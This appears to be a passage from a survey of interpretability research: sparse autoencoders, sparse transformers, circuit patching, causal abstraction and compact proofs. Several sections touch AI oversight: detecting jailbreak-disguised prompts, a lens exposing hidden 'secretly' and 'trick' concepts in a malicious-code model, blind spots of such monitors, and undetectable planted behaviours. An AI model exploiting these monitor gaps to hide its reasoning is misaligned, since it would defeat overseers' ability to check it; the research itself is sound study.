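To test whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE might combine concepts. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each shape activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, every shape activates only one, so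 the penalty is lower even if the network stores colour and shape separately. The second SAE also has a sparsity penalty, so the latents it finds are not necessarily the network's own units either. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether such units exist, and recommended choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still learn the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. An argument that depends on ruling out every feature on a list is therefore weak if the only evidence for the list is a low reconstruction error.

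SAEs could still be useful without being complete. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They tried to detect prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, additions meant to get around a model's refusals. The hard cases also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters. Some of the jailbreaks and harmless requests appeared only in the final test.

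The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the activations and learns its weights from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions were also worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

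The SAE may not be the only cause of the failure. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe may have found a useful mixture of several concepts. The SAE did help them discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which they then corrected. They still decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because other groups had reached similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could match SAEs even at finding spurious patterns in data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

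These results suggest that SAEs do not capture all of a model's concepts and, so far, are not the best way to detect a known concept. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to explore a model when nobody knows what to look for, a use that Smith and colleagues still consider promising.

### Features on a circle

Some features need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the language models Mistral and Llama arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. A position on a circle takes two coordinates. If month k is at the angle 2πk/12, January has the same cosine as November and the same sine as May, so neither the cosine nor the sine alone identifies it. An SAE can describe the circle with several latents around its edge, but someone who reads them one at a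 time could miss that they represent parts of the same feature.

A model that represents the months as a circle could answer "What month is four months after November?" by rotating November's position by four twelfths of a turn. This method would work equally well for "four months after January". But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, and only 55 per cent of those that ran past December. The paper concludes that the model adds ordinary decimal numbers and then has trouble subtracting 12. GPT-2 also has circular representations, but it can hardly do the task at all. So a correct description of how a network stores a concept may not reveal how, or whether, the network uses that concept in a calculation.

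### Networks trained to be sparse

The other way to deal with superposition is to train a network that has little of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. A unit with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others.

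They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they deleted as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the error below a fixed limit. To delete a part, they froze its activation at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks of similar ability. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

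The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses nine. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, so a claim about all inputs would also have to account for the other 32 connections.

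Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens gives 0.2, which is above the threshold, while a flat list with one open bracket among ten gives 0.1. But a nested list with two open brackets among 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so we would expect the network to close it with only one bracket. We would also expect unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment to make the network close a flat list with two.

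Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and confirmed them on the network. This is much stronger evidence that they understood the network than a plausible label for a unit would be, because the predictions could have been wrong. The failures also show that removing most of the superposition does not by itself make a network reliable, since the bracket circuit is simple and readable but computes the wrong function. Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability.

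The main drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, and each took about a day.

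*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

To apply their method to existing networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network's activations, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary. They suggest training a sparse network in this way for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, instead of for a whole model.

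### Concepts that a model can name

Researchers can also look only for the features that matter most for a model's reasoning, instead of trying to list them all. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in a layer's activation space for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation slightly in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later in the text. The method averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, so the direction reflects the model's general tendency to produce the token.

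There are more such directions than dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a combination of them in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe each activation by a combination of at most about 25 directions, and call the set of all these combinations the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The model answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". They then extracted the model's full representations of many concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent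 of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the outside parts scaled to the same size, although the outside parts carry about 93 per cent of the variance.

For safety work, the lens can reveal what a model does not write. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But the absence of a word is much weaker evidence. In another experiment, the model read a passage that called for an adjective as the next word. When the model was asked to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared among the lens's leading words. When it was asked to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared there. The model used the property both times, so a monitor that searched the J-space for it would have missed it in the second case. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly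 meaningless in about the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, where the lens cannot rule anything out.

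## Tests of circuit explanations (2024 to 2026)

A model circuit is a claim about how a network combines the features it stores, which a list of those features doesn't show. Researchers test such claims by changing activations while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. Gao and colleagues tested the circuits of their sparse transformers this way. The results are harder to interpret in ordinary networks, because very different explanations can pass the same test.

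### Patching

A language model that reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and in 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it in the smallest GPT-2 model. The main tool for finding and checking such circuits is patching:

1. Run the model on the sentence above and record its activations.
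2. Run it on a version in which Juana does the giving, so that the right answer is "Kristi", and record those activations too.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the activation of one part, such as an attention head, with its activation from the second sentence.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Juana" towards "Kristi".

Suppose the model scores "Juana" 3 points higher than "Kristi" on the first sentence and 3 points lower on the second. If patching one head reduces the lead from 3 to 0, that head alone accounts for half of the 6-point difference. If the lead stays at 3, either the head does nothing here or other parts of the model compensate for it. Repeating this for every head gives a list of candidates.

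To test a whole circuit, researchers keep its activations from the first sentence and patch the rest of the model with activations from different sentences. If the model still answers "Juana", the circuit is sufficient for that sentence.

The result can depend on the replacement values. Setting an activation to zero is simple, but the unit may never produce zero on its own. If a unit is always close to 5 and later layers rely on that, setting it to zero damages the model even though the unit carries no information about the sentence. Researchers therefore often use the unit's average, as Gao and colleagues did, or its value on another input.

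Patching can also test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Pythia language models. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second person named in a sentence is the giver, and it answers with the other person's name. The test replaces the variable's value with its value from another sentence and makes the corresponding patch in the model. If the model follows the algorithm, the two should then give the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches for which they do.

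The variable need not be stored in any particular unit, so the researchers trained a linear map (essentially a rotation of the activation space) to put it into a few coordinates, which they then swapped between sentences. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of the swaps rose roughly as the model's own performance did and was nearly perfect by the end of training, as one would expect if the model learned to track who gives.

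A successful swap doesn't prove that the model normally uses the swapped coordinates. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can change the answer by activating a parallel pathway. Other researchers have replied that this conclusion depends on how one evaluates the swap and what one means by a cause.

### Attribution graphs

Patching whole attention heads gives a coarse explanation because one head may have many unrelated roles. Single units are also poor building blocks because of superposition. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues instead built circuits from the latents of a sparse network trained to imitate part of the model.

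The researchers replaced the small networks that follow attention in each layer with a cross-layer transcoder. At layer l, it computes latents from the model's current activations x:

aₗ = σ(Eₗ xₗ),

where σ sets most of them to zero. It then approximates the output of layer l's small network by adding up contributions from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗ a₁ + … + Dₗ,ₗ aₗ.

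An attribution graph shows how these latents produce one token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. The arrow from latent s to latent t has the strength

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

If two latents with activations 2 and 1 feed a third through weights of 1.5 and −1, their arrows have strengths 3 and −1, and the third latent receives a total of 2. The sums are exact because the researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt.

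In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for outputting "DAG". Each path went through latents for using that word's first letter in the right position. Other latents represented that the text was partway through an acronym starting with N.

Several parts of the computation remain unexplained. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced the small networks outright, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50 per cent of test prompts. All the prompts were ones that the original model completed correctly with a confidence below 80 per cent. For the graphs, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in, which guarantees that the outputs match exactly. The error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't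 explain how the errors arise.

A full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Because attention is frozen, a graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no visible influence, and the researchers suspect that it acted mainly by changing where the model attended. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs four months later.

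Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the transcoder may use different mechanisms from the model it imitates. They therefore changed the model's activations along the directions of particular latents and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Each graph covers only one prompt. The weights that would apply to all prompts were often harder to interpret because of interference, though the researchers used them to explain how the model adds small numbers.

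### Several explanations for one network

Several different circuits can get a perfect score on the same patching test. For example, a network could have one on-off input, four hidden units that each copy it, and an output unit that fires if at least two of the copies are on. Reproducing the network's behaviour on both inputs takes two hidden units, and any two will do, so there are six smallest circuits, all perfectly faithful. Patching one hidden unit at a time would find none of them, because changing a single copy never changes the output.

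If the behaviour were harmful, finding and deleting one of the six circuits would not stop it, because the other two units would still make the output fire. The accurate description is "any two of these four units", which covers all four.

The same problem arises with algorithms. Suppose three hidden units copy the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the output unit adds them up. One hypothesis is that the network first computes a = x₁ + x₂ and then adds x₃. The test replaces the part of the hidden vector along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from another input. The output becomes a′ + x₃, where a′ is the other input's value of a, exactly as the hypothesis predicts. The hypotheses that the network first computes x₂ + x₃ or x₁ + x₃ also pass their corresponding tests perfectly, even though the network adds all three numbers in one step.

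According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the variety of possible circuits perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Researchers find different circuits depending on how they carry out the analysis, including the smallest part of the network they consider.

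Such disagreements also occur in published work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms, though both explanations seemed valid. This is more troubling than the example above, where all six circuits are parts of one true description. Here, at least one group is wrong about the model, and neither group's tests revealed the error.

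### When any algorithm fits

The tests on Pythia belong to a broader framework, causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from activations to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction the definition becomes almost empty. They made five assumptions:

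1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. This is true of texts.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
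5. The network solves the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly, at least for interventions that take their values from other inputs. The proof constructs a map for each layer. For the mango sentence, the model's activations identify the sentence by the second assumption, so a nonlinear map can translate them into a pair of labels, "the second person gives" and "mango sentence". Swapping in the variable from another sentence changes the pair to "the first person gives" and "mango sentence". No actual input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. The map is defined to use activations for which the model outputs "Kristi", as the algorithm predicts.

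Doing this for every combination of sentences gives a perfect score. But the map now contains a table of the algorithm's answers, so the score is very little evidence of how the network works.

The assumptions don't always hold. The triangle code for three features, for example, stores some different inputs as the same vector, so no map can separate them. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost surely lose no information, but only if they compute with exact real numbers. The researchers also acknowledge that some networks cannot produce every output.

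Their experiments show that, in practice, a very flexible map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm for a task it cannot perform. They used small invertible networks as maps and trained them to make the swaps succeed. With these maps, Pythia models with random weights scored 100 per cent, although such models cannot do the task. The fully trained models with 160 and 410 million parameters could solve the task. Those with 31 and 70 million could not, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately.

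The maps failed for one algorithm in another task, which was to decide whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The algorithm stores the first vector and does the rest in one step. Every kind of map scored about 50 per cent for it, no better than chance. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training didn't find it. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small.

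More importantly, the flexible maps scored low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. They had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to identify who gives. So the theorem weakens the case for concluding that a network uses an algorithm just because some map works. It is much less of a problem for tests where researchers fix the map in advance, such as patching a whole attention head.

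### The cost of finding circuits

Finding a circuit may take too much computation, even if researchers agree on what counts as one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified the main search problems for ordinary layered networks, treating a circuit as a set of units. They distinguished local problems, where the circuit only has to work on given inputs, from global problems, where it has to work on every possible input.

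| What to find or decide | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the behaviour alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A limited number of units whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of units that produce the behaviour when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of units that includes part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
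| Whether the behaviour survives the removal of any few units from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Units that are active on one list of examples and inactive on another | Fast | Open |
| A sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Fast | Open |
| A patched circuit with one known breaking point | Fast | Open |

NP-complete problems have short certificates for "yes" answers, and coNP-complete problems have them for "no" answers. Here, the certificate for a "no" is a set of units whose removal changes the network's output. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than either. Finding a small circuit that works on all inputs requires searching through many candidates, and checking even one means proving that it agrees with the full network on every input, which is itself a verification problem. The proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cover only stated regions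 of inputs.

The gap between local and global problems partly explains why some circuits pass every test on a dataset but fail on other inputs. Methods that are fast because they use only given examples cannot be expected to find circuits that work on all inputs.

The search for small circuits remains intractable even in shallower networks, or when a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one is acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation and proved that none works in general for the hard versions of the sufficient-circuit problem. For the local versions that are NP-complete, researchers can translate the search into a satisfiability problem, which a good solver may be able to solve.

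Testing whether a behaviour survives removing units is also practical for given inputs if the set of units is small. Ten units, for example, give at most 1,024 combinations to try.

The versions with one known breaking point are easier because they require only a sufficient circuit and one unit whose removal breaks it. The full network reproduces its own behaviour. If its units are deleted one at a time, in any order, the behaviour has normally changed by the time none are left, so some single deletion must have changed it. The units left just before that deletion form the circuit, and the deleted unit is the breaking point. Repeatedly halving the range of possible steps finds such a deletion in about 13 tests for 8,192 units.

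Such a circuit may contain many units that do nothing. If the first deletion breaks the behaviour, the circuit is the entire network. The breaking point may also be a unit that matters only inside the circuit. In the network with four copies, deleting units 1 and 2 leaves the circuit {3, 4}, with unit 3 as a breaking point, but deleting unit 3 from the full network changes nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, is suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind. The method tests parts one at a time and removes a part if doing so changes the behaviour little. This would explain why it produces interesting results on some tasks but often keeps unnecessary parts, and why its results vary a great deal with the settings.

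As with verification, these results apply to the worst case, so a trained network could still have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the inconsistent results of existing methods are evidence against it.

Redundant or tangled wiring arises by accident during training, but a developer could also hide behaviours in a network on purpose. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find certain planted behaviours.

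### Choosing between explanations

Restricting the allowed maps is the most direct reply to the theorem about causal abstraction. With linear maps, the swap scores for Pythia followed the model's ability much more closely than with flexible ones. But Sutter and colleagues could not turn this into a formal reason to prefer linear maps, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. They advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, without a principled way to weigh one against the other.

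Linear maps also don't make explanations unique. The three accounts of how a network adds three numbers all use linear maps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between explanations. One of them is that a good explanation E is hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k measures complexity. In other words, no small change to the explanation improves its fit by more than it adds in complexity. A map that works like a lookup table does badly by this standard if k counts its entries, since the table needs more of them for every new name. But the ranking of explanations can depend on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three different measures.

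They also give great weight to how well an explanation predicts data that its authors did not have when they devised it. This test is demanding if the new inputs differ in a way that matters. For example, the flexible maps passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues passed a harder test when they used it to predict the network's failures. Successful predictions are still evidence from samples, however, and do not guarantee that an explanation holds in the worst case.

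Researchers can also judge an explanation by its practical uses, such as removing unwanted knowledge from a model or building a more robust classifier. Uniqueness then matters less, because a set of activations that reliably changes the model's answer when swapped is useful even if another set would have worked as well. One such set may be enough to change a behaviour, but guaranteeing that the behaviour never occurs requires ruling out every other way the network could produce it.

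## Proofs built from interpretations (2024 to 2026)

Patching can give a wrong explanation a perfect score, partly because it tests only some inputs and replacement values. A proof has to cover all of them. Since 2024, some researchers have used explanations of a network to shorten proofs about it, and others have used a verifier to prove that a model circuit agrees with the full network.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

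In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task small enough to check completely. A transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has a single attention head, no other layers, and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 such networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks answered correctly on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

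The aim was to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Unlike local robustness, such a bound covers the whole input space, but only as an average. A bound of 95 per cent allows errors on up to 5 per cent of inputs and does not identify which ones.

Each proof consists of a theorem and the record of a calculation. The theorem, proved once on paper, states that the calculation, when run on a network's weights, never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. The record shows the calculation being run on a particular network. It makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. The theorem holds for every network with this architecture, whatever its weights, so the bound is valid even if the explanation is mistaken, though it may be low.

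The longest proof, brute force, runs the network on every input. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proof requires no computation and shows only that the accuracy is at least zero.

### What the network learned

The last of the four numbers provides the query, and the head's output determines a score for each possible answer. Two learned parts do most of the work:

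- **Attend more to larger numbers.** A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, and hardly depends on the query. The softmax therefore gives each number about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it.
- **Copy what is attended to.** Attending to a number raises the score of that same number as an answer. With full attention, its score is on average about 22 points higher than the others.

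For the input (10, 42, 25, 17), almost all the attention goes to 42. A harder input is (41, 41, 42, 41), where 42 gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 per cent. With average copying strength, 42 would then score about 1.5 points higher than 41. The last number also affects the scores directly, without passing through the attention head, typically by about 2.5 points, which is enough to change the answer.

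Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy barely changed.

### How the explanation shortens the proof

The first saving comes from the way attention adds things up. Fix the largest number m, the last number q and some wrong answer. The network errs if the wrong answer's score exceeds that of m. Multiplying this difference by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, turns it into a sum with one term for each of the four numbers. If we ignore order, each term depends only on its own number, because q is fixed. Call the terms for the two remaining numbers c(a) and c(b). Then

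c(a) + c(b) ≤ the larger of 2c(a) and 2c(b).

If the network is right on (m, a, a, q) and on (m, b, b, q), it is also right on (m, a, b, q). The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and there are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose those. It assumes the worst order for the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because these networks mostly ignore position.

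Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every triple, so it relies on the two learned parts. Numbers far below m get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. The proof therefore groups them, assumes the most harmful effect any of them could have, and checks the whole group once. If the check fails, the proof counts every input in the group as wrong. Copying's 22-point advantage is usually much larger than the direct effect of the last number, so the proof can similarly replace that effect with its worst value over all 64 possibilities instead of comparing every pair of m and q.

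| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how little a proof assumes about the network's structure. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. Brute force treats the network as an unknown table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total.

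The averaging step addresses a problem that also affects interval bounds. Suppose two parts of a score depend on the same number, which determines which part is 0 and which is 10. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. The proof gets 10 if it first moves the second part's average for each value of the shared number into the first part. This step doubled the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation.

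The largest reduction in computation depends little on the algorithm the networks learned. The cubic proof uses an inequality that holds for any one-layer, attention-only transformer, and the only fact required about these particular networks is that input order hardly matters. Using knowledge of what the head attends to and copies reduced the computation by another factor of 16, but it also lowered the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points. That loss is hard to justify with 64 numbers. It would be easier to justify with the 50,000 tokens of a typical language model, where the cube is about 10¹⁴ and the square is 2.5 × 10⁹.

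Gross and colleagues also applied their proofs to networks that read longer lists. The cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1 per cent for five numbers, 91.4 per cent for ten and 88.4 per cent for twenty, in under two minutes. The guarantee for twenty numbers depends on the analysis of the network, because brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform.

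### Errors without structure

The attention scores form a table with one row for each query and one column for each number attended to. A single pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, accounts for almost all of the table. In the decomposition that Gross and colleagues used, this pattern has a strength of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest. Replacing the table with this pattern alone reduces the proven accuracy only from 70.2 to 67.5 per cent.

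This table is the product of several matrices that the network stores separately, including those for the embeddings, queries and keys. A still shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately, without multiplying them out. Each simplification leaves a small error with no recognisable pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless. Since the proof contains no information about how these errors combine, it has to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

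Errors without a pattern mostly cancel, like the random pixel changes in Goodfellow and colleagues' example, but the gap between the typical error and the worst-case bound widens with every layer. Suppose each unit in a layer adds up 64 errors of size 0.01, each multiplied by 1/8 or −1/8. The typical sum is √64 × 0.01/8 = 0.01, and the largest possible sum is 64 × 0.01/8 = 0.08. After four such layers, the typical error is still 0.01, while the worst-case bound is 0.01 × 8⁴, or about 41.

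A single loose bound can ruin a proof. In one version, Gross and colleagues simplified the direct effect of the last number and bounded the remainder only crudely. They could then prove an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A tighter bound on the same remainder raised the proven accuracy to 63.3 per cent.

Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors cancel, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, better interpretability tools will not always lead to short worst-case proofs. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

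### Grading explanations

A bad explanation gives a weak bound, so the bound can be used to grade the explanation. Gross and colleagues tested this on proofs that reduce the attention table to its main pattern. The more of a network's table the pattern accounted for, the higher the proven accuracy tended to be, although the proofs were equally long. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this relationship explained about 41 per cent of the variation in proven accuracy between networks.

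Across different types of proof the relationship is reversed, and those that use more understanding prove lower accuracies. A shorter description of a network leaves more out, so a fair comparison has to take length into account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method on these terms. In their view, a good explanation should give a tighter bound than its rivals at the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. (Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself.)

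Their example of two teams proposing inconsistent mechanisms for the same model comes from work on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues published one explanation in 2023, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues published the other in 2024. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, pointed out the conflict and ran compact proofs on networks trained for this task.

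Compact proofs suit such a dispute because researchers can turn each explanation into a proof and compare the bounds. A high bound from a short proof is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what the network does. A low bound is harder to interpret because the explanation may be either wrong or right but with structureless errors left over that the proof can't handle.

Developers could also change the network until it fits the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi and others on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, and its stated aim is to scale compact proofs. This resembles training with interval bounds, which also changes a network to make it easier to verify. The resulting proof would apply only to the retrained network.

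### Proving that a circuit matches the network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, starts from the verifier instead. Katz had earlier led the work on Reluplex. The three researchers wanted to certify that a model circuit C stays close to the full network G throughout a region of inputs:

|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

Verifiers accept one network at a time, so the researchers combine the original network with a copy in which every part outside the circuit has a fixed value, usually zero. Both receive the same input. The combined network outputs both sets of scores, and the specification limits the difference between them, so an ordinary verifier can process the comparison as a standard query.

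The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows why the input region matters. If the circuit keeps the first unit and sets the second to zero, it outputs x, which matches the network for every x between 0 and 1. Tests at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore find no error. For x between 0 and 2, the verifier would find that the difference grows to 1.

A second kind of certificate covers patching, in which the circuit runs on a fixed input x while the parts outside it take their activations from the full network's run on another input z. The verifier must prove that, for every z in a given region, the output stays within δ of the network's normal output on x. In the example, if x is 0.5 and z ranges from 0 to 2, the second unit supplies values from 0 to 1. The output then ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, while the correct output is 0.5. The circuit therefore fails this test for any δ below 1, although it matches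 the correct output exactly when the second unit is set to zero.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits, since the full network is always a faithful circuit of itself. Hadad, Katz and Bassan distinguish four standards of minimality. Their example is a network with two on-off inputs and six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

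| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | All six parts (v₁ is essential, v₆ is not) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal. Removing parts one at a time can miss a smaller faithful circuit. In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing v₂ or v₃ alone makes it unfaithful, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful.

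Several circuits here are correct on every input, as in the network with four copies of one input. The circuit v₁ reads x₂ directly, while v₂ and v₄ recover it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. The strictest standard selects v₁ only because it is smaller, although the full network contains both ways of obtaining x₂.

The main search method starts with the whole network and goes through the parts once, removing each one if the verifier can certify the circuit without it. This always gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network lacks this property because adding v₂ to the faithful circuit v₁ makes it unfaithful.

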